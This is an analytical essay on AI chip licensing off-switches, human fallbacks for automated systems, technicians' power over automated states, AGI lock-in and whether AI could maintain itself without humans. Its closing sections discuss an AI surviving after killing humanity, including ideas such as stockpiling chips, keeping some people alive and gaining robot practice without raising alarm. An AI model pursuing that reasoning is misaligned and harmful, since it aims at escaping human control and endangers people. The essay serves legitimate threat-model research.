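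Part of the barrier had worked. The Israeli army's investigation found that the defences had pushed Hamas to look for ways to attack without tunnels, Ynetnews reported. But confidence in the barrier had led the army to station fewer troops on the border. Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology* describes how cameras and other electronics replaced soldiers.

Remote sensors are useful only if somebody receives their data and can send help. The German broadcaster DW reported that the attackers knocked out surveillance cameras and met little resistance for hours. They also disabled communications at the border bases, which made it harder to call for reinforcements. The army had accepted a smaller force because it expected the sensors to give warning, so too few soldiers were nearby when the sensors and communications failed.

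The attack also came in dozens of places at once, so a reserve large enough for one breach could not have covered them all. The army had no adequate defence plan for a base beside the Erez crossing, according to Ynetnews' *No defense plan, and 120 terrorists took over the base*. Even so, investigators concluded that the soldiers' resistance in the first hour saved many lives.

Israelis disagree about how much of the failure to blame on technology. The army and the domestic security service, Shin Bet, have said their intelligence work relied on technology at the expense of people. Rimer's opinion article *October 7 failure* blames senior commanders and their outdated ideas about security. The army's inquiry partly supports this view. After a short war in May 2021, the army believed it had dealt Hamas a severe blow, and its intelligence officers did not know that Hamas had already considered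 the attack it later carried out, DW reported. A committee led by retired general Sami Turgeman later reviewed 25 of the army's internal investigations and found long-standing structural, cultural and intelligence failures, according to Ynetnews.

The army thought a small force was enough partly because it misjudged Hamas. Reliance on technology made that force look safer than it was, and helps to explain why the defence collapsed so quickly. More soldiers with a practised plan might have limited the damage even with every camera disabled, but better cameras would not have corrected the army's view of Hamas. These conclusions rest largely on the army's investigations of itself, which the committee reviewed instead of starting again.

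### Chips that stop without a licence

Some researchers have proposed AI chips designed to fail closed. Under offline licensing, a licence permits a chip to do a set amount of computing, after which the chip stops or slows down until its owner gets a new licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests this as a way to make stolen or smuggled chips less useful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "pause button" with which a regulator or treaty body could halt large AI projects by refusing to renew licences.

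Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, which would work like this:

1. A block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the licensing body.
2. The licensing body signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a matching public key built permanently into the chip. If the signature is valid, the block increases its usage allowance.
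4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block shuts down the part of the chip it controls.

Petrie chose licences that expire because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to an offline chip in a shielded room. For the same reason, the chip cannot detect whether the licensing body has refused a licence, lost its connection or ceased to exist.

No chips with this kind of off-switch are in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such switches as still needing research and development. It cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

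### If the licensing body disappears

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give people time to restore a broken connection. Suppose each lasts a week in normal use and the renewal dates are evenly spread. If the licensing body vanished, about a seventh of the chips would stop each day, and none would work after a week. Owners could stretch the remaining allowance by running only their most important work. But a chip's allowance resets to zero whenever it is switched on, so a chip that lost power would not work again without a new licence.

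A new licensing body would need the old secret key to issue licences, because the public key is part of the chip. Petrie acknowledges that the chips would be useless forever if every copy of the secret key were lost, and he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Even with backups, governments would have to agree on who may use the key.

The new body would also need a lot of computing equipment. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips have a thousand blocks each and every block needs two licences a day, for a total of two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. In his main design, nobody could stockpile emergency licences, because each licence has to match a new random number.

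Petrie, Aarne and colleagues point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that sharing control among several governments would make abuse harder. It could also make the system more fragile. Suppose five governments hold keys, and each can sign 99% of the time, independently of the others. If all five must sign, licences are available 95% of the time (0.99^5). If any three are enough, the figure is 99.999%, but three governments could then act against the wishes of the other two. Ansari's list of unanswered questions includes what to do when a signatory doesn't respond.

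Other designs fail less abruptly. Ansari describes a scheme from the research institute RAND in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance, so 100 expired chips could do the work of one licensed chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also considers chips that can prove what their owners have used them for but never block anything. Governments would have to punish violations by other means. If the inspectors disappeared, the chips would keep working, but nobody would enforce the rule.

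If the licensing body were lost, the fail-closed design would harm hospitals, businesses and others who relied on the chips for legitimate work, while the fail-open design would harm the people the rule was supposed to protect from dangerous AI. Petrie's fail-closed design makes more sense if a few weeks of unlicensed computing could be catastrophic than if the main concern is smuggling. It also makes the licensing body a tempting target, since whoever controls or destroys it can stop every chip. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that gives someone else that power.

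### A manual fallback and its price

A manual fallback requires people who can do the machine's task when it stops, and it doesn't appear by itself. In Houston, police officers wrote an average of 18,738 red-light tickets a year in the last three years of the camera programme. In the following four years they averaged 16,998 a year, or 9% fewer, although the camera at one junction alone had been producing about 17,000 a year. When Dutch prosecutors could not log in to their systems in July 2025, the courts were still working out how to keep criminal trials going, according to NL Times.

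A credible fallback has four parts:

- **Trained staff.** They need to have done the task recently, because skills fade without practice, as Bainbridge argued. They also need to be close enough to start within hours.
- **Legal authority.** A law that lets a city fine car owners on camera evidence may not cover a reading from a hand-held radar. Somebody must also have the power to declare an outage, open a jammed lock by hand, or sign licences in place of a missing official.
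- **Equipment.** The staff need radar guns, keys, paper forms and radios that don't depend on the failed system.
- **Regular drills.** Managers should switch the machine off at some sites, with little warning, and see whether the staff can take over.

For the invented network of 500 posts, a city might train 60 police officers who normally do other work. With invented prices, the yearly cost would be:

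- training and drills: 60 officers × 6 days × $600 = $216,000
- radar guns, including replacement and calibration: $24,000
- one coordinator: $120,000

The fallback would cost $360,000 in total, or $720 for each of the 500 posts. A red-light camera in Houston cost almost $90,000 a year to run, including its share of the fixed costs. At that price, 500 posts would cost almost $45 million a year, so the fallback would add less than 1%.

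If the cameras failed, 60 officers working in two shifts a day could watch only 30 posts at a time, or 6% of the network, and would catch far fewer drivers than working cameras do. Each day, $36,000 worth of other police work would go undone. Putting an officer at every post for the same two shifts would take 1,000 people. The city therefore has to decide in advance which 30 posts matter most, and keep the choice secret or change it often.

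Drills are the easiest part to cut, because an untested fallback looks the same on paper as a working one. Suppose something disables the fallback once every three years on average, such as trained officers changing jobs or a new radio system that doesn't work with the old handsets. The fallback would then be out of order 15% of the time with yearly drills and 51% of the time with drills every five years, according to the formula for hidden faults.

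## Whether maintenance workers can restrain an automated state

A police officer who stands in for a broken speed camera can refuse to issue fines. The option to refuse matters more when a ruler wants to jail opponents or break up protests. Rulers have needed many soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out such orders, and any of them might refuse, delay or warn the victims. Automated enforcement reduces the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

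### A police force without police

*The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and members of parliament barricaded the doors. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle, and he pulled it back and pointed it at her. She asked whether he was ashamed of himself, and he backed down.

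Tokson argues that a machine would have followed its orders. Machines also don't tell journalists about abuses. In the extreme case, one person commanding an automated police force could control an area without human supporters.

China has the largest system of this kind. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, counts 700 million surveillance cameras, or one for every two citizens. He describes the present system as corrupt, costly and dependent on a lot of human effort. The Communist Party wants to replace much of that effort with AI-controlled drones, driverless cars and humanoid robots. But when Weber wrote, police robots could only identify suspicious behaviour, not arrest anyone. He quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that the party's millions of informers have done more to suppress dissent than its cameras.

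Automation could also solve an old problem for dictators. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky explains that a capable general is useful in a war but well placed to lead a coup. Dictators have therefore often appointed loyal mediocrities and governed badly as a result. With a capable machine that has no ambitions, they would not have to choose between competence and loyalty.

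### The technicians' veto

One reply is that the ruler would still depend on people, but on technicians instead of police officers. The argument has three premises:

1. The machines need technicians and suppliers.
2. These people can refuse to work.
3. Their refusal stops enforcement before the ruler can replace them.

There is good evidence that today's machines need people. Weber notes that police robots need downtime for recharging and maintenance, and Gunitsky points out that AI systems need a small staff of engineers and data scientists.

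The reply applies a broader theory by the American political scientist Gene Sharp. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), Sharp argued that rulers get all their power from other people's labour, skills, money and belief in their right to rule. Even punishment requires someone to carry it out. People obey out of habit, fear, self-interest or a sense of duty, and if enough of them stop obeying, the ruler's power disappears.

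The social scientist Brian Martin objected in 1989 that Sharp treated obedience too much as an individual choice. A technician with a mortgage, in a country where the state is the main employer, has less freedom to refuse than the theory suggests. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung pointed out that withdrawing cooperation puts pressure on a ruler only if the ruler needs that cooperation. People a government wants to drive out have little to withhold, so they may need help from others the government does depend on, who in an automated state might be technicians.

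### Berlin, March 1920

On 13 March 1920, about 5,000 soldiers seized Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor. Most of the soldiers came from a naval brigade that the German government had ordered to disband. Senior army officers refused to fire on the brigade, and most of the elected government fled. A call for a general strike went out in the names of the government's Social Democratic members, and the trade unions backed it.

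By Monday 15 March, the strike had stopped trains, trams and newspapers in Berlin and cut off gas, electricity and much of the water supply. Perhaps 12 million people joined it across the country. Senior civil servants refused to work for Kapp, and the central bank would not pay him without an authorised signature. He gave up on 17 March, after four days.

Sharp used the Kapp Putsch as an example of a coup that noncooperation defeated. The strike was probably decisive in making Kapp's position hopeless so quickly, but he had also planned badly, many army commanders outside Berlin waited to see who would win, and the city's security police turned against him on the last day. The civil servants might have made it impossible for him to govern even if the power had stayed on.

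Most of the pressure came from people who stopped operating services rather than repairing them. In the hypothetical camera network, about 477 of the 500 posts would still have been working after four days of a strike by the repair crews alone.

### The Iranian oil strikes

Iran's revolution was a longer test. Refinery workers began to strike in September 1978, and workers in the southern oilfields joined them in October. By early November, output had fallen by well over half from nearly six million barrels a day. Oil exports paid for much of the government's budget.

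The Shah appointed a military government on 6 November. It sent troops to the oilfields, arrested strike leaders and threatened to dismiss anyone who stayed away. Most strikers returned within about two weeks, and output recovered.

Iran's oil workers walked out again in early December 1978. By the end of the month the country had stopped exporting oil and was producing too little for its own needs. The Shah left on 16 January 1979, and his last government fell on 11 February.

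Shopkeepers had also closed the bazaars, civil servants and customs officers had gone on strike, and power workers had blacked out Tehran during state television's evening news. Huge crowds marched in December, conscripts deserted, and the Shah, who was ill with cancer, hesitated between concessions and force. The oil strike deprived the government of money, but nobody can say whether it would have fallen without the marches and desertions.

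Air force technicians known as homafars, whom the Shah had recruited to maintain his American aircraft, contributed to the final collapse of his regime by fighting with rifles, not by leaving aircraft unrepaired. They declared their support for the opposition leader, Ayatollah Khomeini. On 9 February 1979 the Shah's Imperial Guard fought them at an air base in Tehran, and civilians came to help the technicians. Two days later the army declared itself neutral.

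The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that oil gives workers less leverage than coal did. Oil needs fewer workers, and companies can replace supplies lost to a strike by sending tankers from elsewhere. These replacement supplies protect oil buyers more than they protect a government that depends on exports from its own fields.

### Eight hours or seventeen years

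The two strikes show that a refusal to work can bring down a government, but a repair strike would be much slower. In the invented network, the time until half the posts are dead depends on who stops work:

| Who stops work | Time until half the posts are dead |
|---|---|
| Electricity workers | About 8 hours, when the backup batteries run out |
| Repair technicians | 58 days |
| Makers of the control board | About 17 years, even with no spares |

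The last figure assumes that 4% of the boards fail each year and that technicians keep repairing everything else. A chip maker's refusal to sell would therefore have almost no effect on a ruler who already has enough machines, though it could stop the ruler from buying more.

The staff who run the central computers could act fastest, by taking them offline, as the Dutch prosecutors did with theirs in 2025. But disconnecting a computer is sabotage if the ruler has forbidden it, and is much riskier than staying home from work.

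For a repair strike to work, the machines have to fail before the government finds replacements and before the strikers run out of money or courage. If the government can train soldiers within two months to do the repairs, about half the posts will still be working when the soldiers start. The Iranian oil workers' first strike failed in less than two months.

The strike also has to be nearly unanimous. Suppose a crew of ten can just keep up with six failures a day, and three of them stay at work. Those three can make 1.8 repairs a day, enough to keep 150 posts working indefinitely (1.8 ÷ 0.012). The ruler could put those 150 around ministries and public squares.

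### Buying, watching and replacing technicians

A small group of specialists is cheaper to bribe than an army, so a ruler could offer each specialist much more. If officers and technicians all earn $60,000 a year (an invented figure), doubling the pay of the 1,000 officers needed to do the cameras' work would cost $60 million a year, while doubling the pay of ten technicians would cost $600,000.

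Small numbers also help the technicians keep a planned strike secret. If each person who knows of the plan has an independent 5% chance of informing on the others, ten people have about a 60% chance of keeping it secret (0.95^10), while a thousand have practically none.

AI may make informers unnecessary. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), Maria Nagawa warns that autocrats could use AI surveillance to find officials who delay orders, leak documents or refuse to cooperate. They could use the same software to monitor repair crews. A technician who deliberately worked slowly would stand out in the repair records, unless many others also worked slowly.

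People under automated surveillance sometimes succeed in resisting it. Gunitsky describes a Chinese anti-corruption system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, who had the advantage of being part of the government that had to run it.

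The American government showed in 1981 that a state can cope without most of the specialists who run a system. About 13,000 air traffic controllers went on strike that August, and President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them within days. Supervisors, military controllers and people who had not joined the strike kept well over half of scheduled flights running. The strike failed, although rebuilding the workforce took years.

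Foreign companies can supply replacements too, as American contractors did for the Afghan Air Force. Foreign workers are less likely to sympathise with local protesters, but they can leave when the work becomes dangerous or their own government tells them to. Many foreign oil workers left Iran after gunmen killed Paul Grimm, an American oil executive, in December 1978.

The workers who could stop a surveillance network fastest would hurt the public before they hurt the ruler, whose palace probably has generators when most homes and many clinics do not. In Berlin the strikers' own families went without water and light. Iranian oil workers partly avoided this problem in January 1979, when Khomeini's representatives arranged for them to produce enough oil for domestic use but not for export. Electricity workers can't easily cut power to cameras alone when the cameras share a supply with the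 surrounding houses.

Technicians who can block a dictator's orders can also block an elected government's laws, including those most people support. Chilean truck owners used similar leverage in October 1972, when they went on strike against President Salvador Allende, who had won an election two years earlier. His government survived the strike, using a network of telex machines to direct the few trucks it still controlled.

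An automated state depends on technicians, but their refusal to work would not reliably restrain it. If repair crews refused alone, their refusal would usually take effect too slowly, and they would usually be too easy to replace. Their refusal matters more when power workers, officials and police refuse at the same time, because the ruler then has fewer people to send as replacements and less time to train them.

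### False alarms and unwilling police

Recent writers on authoritarian AI often emphasise weaknesses other than dependence on maintenance workers. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that a system for predicting who will become a threat must make mistakes. It will flag and anger many innocent people if officials set it to act on weak evidence, and miss real opponents if they require strong evidence.

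Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and classifies each person correctly 99% of the time. It would flag about ten real threats and 10,000 innocent people, so about one alarm in a thousand would be correct. If police check each alarm by hand, the backlog removes much of the benefit of automation. They also expect opponents to change their behaviour once they learn what the system looks for, and local officials to distort the data to please their superiors.

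They claim no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. The trade-off would remain, but better accuracy could make it much less severe. At 99.99% accuracy, the same system would raise about 100 false alarms, which a police force could easily check. The argument is strongest for people who are trying to hide, because greater accuracy would be hard to achieve against them. False alarms matter less to a ruler who doesn't mind jailing innocent people.

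Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that finding someone through surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because autocrats still rely on coercion by people who can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran's experience in January 2026 supports this argument. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, cameras failed to keep millions of protesters off the streets, and the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll they say may have exceeded 30,000. Even perfectly maintained cameras would not have saved the regime if those armed men had refused to act.

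Identification errors and disobedient police can limit an automated state even when its machines are well maintained. A camera in perfect repair can identify the wrong person, and a police officer can ignore an accurate report. Robots that made arrests would remove the problem of disobedient police but add more machines to repair. A government could therefore solve any one of the problems of accuracy, obedience and maintenance and still have the other two.

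### An institution that lasts a million years

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider a state that would not need human workers. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that an institution run by such AI could feasibly pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but they don't claim that this is likely.

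The institution would store its goals digitally, with error correction and copies in many places. AI systems that shared those goals would do its work, and fresh copies of the original system would check them for changed goals. If the institution already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could watch everyone else closely enough to prevent a rebellion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are fairly confident about storing the goals and preventing rebellion, but less sure that the AI systems would keep the same goals.

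If AI could do all the work an institution needs, including producing energy and materials, the institution would no longer depend on human technicians. People outside it could not harm it by striking, so opponents would have to attack it. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that such an institution could still let people change its policies by voting, but they could no longer back up their votes by refusing to work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* of a related danger, that an AI workforce could be made loyal only to an institution's leaders.

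To stop depending on human workers, an automated state would need AI to do more than surveillance. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, renting enough processors to match the computing power of one human brain cost roughly $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, an AI using that much computing power to watch one person day and night would cost about $88,000 a year. The paper predicts that the price will fall a long way. But part of that rent pays people to run the data centre, make the chips and generate the power, and AI would have to do all of their jobs too.

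If the assumption fails, the goals can survive only as long as working computers can read them. In an online comment, Finnveden estimated that five petabytes of storage could preserve one petabyte of data for a billion years. He added that this would require a functioning civilization to supply electricity and replace failing hardware.

Extra copies of an AI cannot make up for missing repairs, because every copy needs a working computer. Suppose an institution has a million computers, 10% of those still working fail each year, and nobody can replace them. On average, only one is left after 131 years (1,000,000 × 0.9^131 ≈ 1). Starting with a billion computers would add only 66 years. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises a later paper on such institutions, recommends keeping copies of the AI in several places. This protects against a fire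 or a bomb, but not against a lack of replacement computers.

The assumption might also hold only in part, with AI doing nearly everything but still needing people to make one chemical or to repair machines in awkward places. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AI well below human ability in some areas might be enough, and that an institution could get some essential services from several independent providers. The remaining workers' leverage would depend on the same delays as in the camera network. An institution with a ten-year stock of the chemical could outlast a long strike and train new workers, but one that still needed people to run its power stations might have only hours to replace them.

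An institution could keep a small human workforce obedient for a long time by paying the workers well and choosing their successors carefully, but it would have to succeed again with each generation. If it had a 99.9% chance of keeping the workers' cooperation through each 25-year generation, it would have a 50% chance of lasting about 17,000 years. That is a small fraction of a million years, but longer than any state has lasted.

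## Whether AI systems could maintain themselves

People still do almost all the physical work of looking after the computers that an AI-run institution would depend on.

AI systems run in data centres, mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and turn nearly all their electricity into heat. If the power fails, the chips stop when the backup supply runs out. If the cooling fails, they overheat and shut down, often within minutes. If new chips stop arriving, the data centre keeps working but slowly loses capacity as its existing chips fail.

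### What breaks in a data centre

Training a large AI model uses thousands of GPUs, and usually all of them must work at once. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, interruptions occurred about every three hours, according to figures it published in 2024. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers on a newer job with about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them, and faulty memory was the most common problem.

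Larger clusters fail more often. Meta's engineers expected a cluster of 100,000 GPUs to have a failure every 18 minutes. Each restart took up to ten minutes, which left 44% of the time for training. They raised this to 80% by keeping the rest of the cluster training while the affected part restarted.

Software already handles many server failures by finding the bad server and removing it from the job. The hardest cases for Meta were numerical errors, including some in which a server kept running but produced wrong numbers. Engineers traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers, and some of the searches took days.

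Many faults need no physical repair. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days among 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. At least ten were of kinds that software can normally clear by restarting the job, the chip or the server. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of use.

An AI could order a restart as easily as a person can, but some repairs must be done by hand. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), repairs range from a software reboot to handing the server to its vendor. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its GPU servers ran for 67 hours between failures on average and took 0.3 hours to recover, so they were available 99.5% of the time. But if a reboot didn't work, the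 server stayed out of use until somebody replaced the GPU. During testing, one memory fault lasted 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it.

### How a cluster shrinks

Counts of interruptions don't show how many chips fail permanently, and estimates of that number vary widely. Tom's Hardware calculated from the Llama 3 record that about 9% of GPUs would fail each year, though some of those probably worked again after a restart. An anonymous online compilation, *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, estimates permanent failures at about 4% a year and acknowledges that no source reports the rate directly.

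Two much more extreme estimates of how long chips last come from the same machine, the American supercomputer Titan, which ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a loss of 30% a year because Titan's GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, looked only at the GPUs at the bottom of Titan's cabinets, where the cold air came in. More than 95% of those survived three years, and in the best positions more than 90% survived six. Good cooling therefore seems to make chips last much longer.

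Without replacements, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would shrink in the same way as the camera network without spare boards:

| Yearly failure rate | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 82,000 | 67,000 | 17 years |
| 9% | 64,000 | 41,000 | 8 years |
| 30% | 22,000 | 5,000 | 2.3 years |

Other parts of the server fail as well. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failing at a rate of 2 to 5% a month, with many failures needing the vendor's help. If every failure needed that help and the vendor never came, half the hardware would be out of use in 14 to 35 months. Technicians could slow the decline by taking parts from broken servers, but an AI would need robots to do that.

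Companies often replace chips long before they break. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years. That loss wouldn't matter to an AI that couldn't get newer chips, since an old GPU can still do calculations. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that operators of the French supercomputer Jean Zay run GPUs hard for five or six years and then move them to lighter work. The assessment spreads the cooling system's emissions over 20 years and the power equipment's over 25.

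If everybody died, a data centre on the public grid would lose power long before its chips wore out. Its backup generators might have fuel for a day or two.

### The AI Impacts argument

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that the AI would probably doom itself too, because people run the power stations and make the replacement parts. GPUs last perhaps five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to make new ones is in the heads of engineers in several countries, so an AI that killed them would have nobody to replace its chips.

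AI Impacts considered several objections to the idea that AI systems would depend on people. A very capable AI might work out how to maintain itself and its supply chains alone, but without practice it would be risking its future on skills it couldn't be sure it had. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factory more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could persuade or enslave the people it needs, but it would have to control all of them, in many countries.

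The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answered that an AI with long-term goals needs to survive to pursue them, while an AI without such goals has less reason to seize power. It conceded that some people commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do the equivalent.

The reply about practice depends on people objecting to what they see. But a company that installs robots in a chip factory to save money does so openly, and an AI could learn the work there with the company's approval. The AI might have years of practice before anyone worried about its independence.

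One reader complained that AI Impacts had never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so had overlooked obvious partial solutions. For example, an AI could stockpile chips, run them cooler, switch off most of its copies, or keep some people alive to do the work. None of these would make it permanently independent, but each would give it more time.

### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

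A participant in another online discussion imagined a minimal surviving system. All humans are dead, and one AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, runs on a single chip with a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. Solar panels can last 30 years, and GPUs might last for decades if the robots kept them cool and free of dust.

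The AI copies would then have plenty of time to rebuild a chip industry, and could choose simpler methods than today's. Machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons are far too slow for commercial chipmakers, but they are much easier to build than ASML's lithography machines. An AI with no competitors could make up for their low speed by filling warehouses with them.

A critic answered that the grid would collapse within days and power stations would break down within weeks or months. When he noticed that the imagined AI had its own solar panel, he agreed that it could rebuild, though painfully and slowly. He still expected the first AI capable of this to need far more computing power.

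Whether an AI system could maintain itself depends heavily on how much computing power it needs. The type of GPU used to train Llama 3 draws up to 700 watts. A 400-watt solar panel might average 60 watts over day and night, so each GPU would need about 12 panels, plus batteries. Two robots might manage the equipment for one GPU, but an AI that needed 10,000 GPUs would need 120,000 panels, plus more for cooling.

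Robots are another weak point for an AI system trying to maintain itself. Cheap remote-controlled robots can already vacuum a floor and cook a meal, but opening up a stranger's solar installation and wiring it to salvaged car batteries is harder. An AI with only two robots might be unable to keep itself running if both broke down in the same week.

### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed a stricter test in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She defined a completely self-sufficient AI population as AI systems together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots that would let them keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

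Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires machinery that already exists, so an AI that could run a power station is not self-sufficient while people still run the power stations. An AI that survived by salvaging parts would not qualify either if it could never make a new chip. Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and probably would within ten.

Later, in Planned Obsolescence, she described an easier milestone called adequacy, the point at which machines could produce anything at all in an industry without people. She argued that no major industry has reached it. Farm machinery has multiplied harvests, but the tractors would sit idle if nobody could do farm work. She expects AI research to reach adequacy before chip factories and power stations do.

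*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need, from self-repair to mining, and concludes that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century without human help. But its difficulty ratings for these technologies came from language models, so they are weak evidence.

### Ten years or fifty

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in 2026, is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robots and driverless cars. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen. Cotra still thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years.

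Lee is cautious because he has seen how slowly machines can spread even when they work well. Six years earlier, he saw delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon.

Some of the disagreement is about numbers. Cotra said that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they make 10,000 in the first year and double production every year, the total ever made will be:

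- 1.3 million after 7 years
- 10 million after 10 years
- 164 million after 14 years

Cotra said an AI civilisation would need millions of bodies. This trend would supply them within her ten-year timeframe if the robots didn't wear out. Lee thought going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years, and the same trend passes 100 million in year 14. The two could therefore agree on the speed of growth and still disagree by decades about the date, because Lee doesn't think a good enough prototype exists yet.

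### Robot hands

Cotra thinks that humanoid robots aren't very useful yet mainly because their software is poor. If so, better AI could make existing bodies much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, a task that is harder for robots than dancing.

Some evidence supports each view. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina in about 1,250 hours of work. Carrying parts to a fixed machine is the kind of job that Lee said factories still gave to people. But Figure also found that the forearm failed more often than any other part of the robot. The robots did one repetitive task, and the company was reporting on its own product.

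Lee admitted that clumsy hands might not matter if robots became cheap and reliable, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Most factory robots don't have hands. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, mostly specialised machines such as fixed arms. People still set up and repair these robots.

### Robots that repair robots

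A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries by itself. Lee gave the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. Another robot could do the repair, but its time has to come from somewhere:

share of robot labour spent repairing robots = days of labour per repair ÷ days of work between faults

If each robot breaks down once a week and a repair takes another robot two days, repairs take up 29% of all robot labour. If a repair takes seven days, the robots do nothing except repair each other. If each robot runs for 200 days between faults, two-day repairs take up only 1%. These figures exclude the labour of making spare parts.

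Lee accepted that an AI that needed only a thousand robot bodies could keep working despite weekly breakdowns. But he thought it would need tens of millions, and that repairing them would be an industry in itself.

### The mine in Chile

Many of the tasks that machines can't do are small and far apart. Lee mentioned mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under floors to connect cables. Even if a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do the other 1%.

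Suppose an AI economy has 50,000 sites, and each needs a person for 15 minutes a day at an unpredictable time. The work totals 12,500 hours a day, enough for about 1,600 people working eight hours each. But keeping one person at every site around the clock, in three shifts, takes 150,000 people. Automating more of the work at a site doesn't reduce the number of people needed there until no task requires a person.

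Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these remaining tasks, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. A robot could also stay on standby at a remote mine for years without pay or company, provided it still worked when needed.

### Skills that nobody wrote down

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the workers' knowledge is tacit. Cotra answered that companies would train AI on these tasks beforehand, since chip factories can't keep up with demand. A more capable AI could also learn a missing skill by trial and error.

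Training beforehand would help a lot, because an AI that has learned a skill can copy it exactly, which no apprentice can do. But someone first has to give the AI access to the work, and Lee wasn't sure that automating the remaining jobs would be very profitable. Trial and error is less dependable than training, as the years spent recovering the Fogbank process showed.

### The last few per cent

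A 1980 NASA summer study looked at a similar problem. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describes a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon that would mine the soil and build a copy of itself in about a year, but nobody has built such a factory.

The designers used the word closure for a system's ability to supply everything it needs to reproduce, including parts, energy and information. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that a system could meet 90 to 96% of its own material needs. The rest, which engineers called vitamin parts, would have to come from Earth and included microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

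At 96% closure, each new 100-ton factory needs four tons of imported parts. Suppose that deliveries from Earth stop when the Moon has one factory and 400 tons of these parts in store, enough for 100 more factories. If the number of factories doubles every year, the store runs out during year 7. Raising closure to 98% halves the imports each factory needs, but because the factories multiply so quickly, the store still runs out during year 8. Growth can continue indefinitely only at 100% closure.

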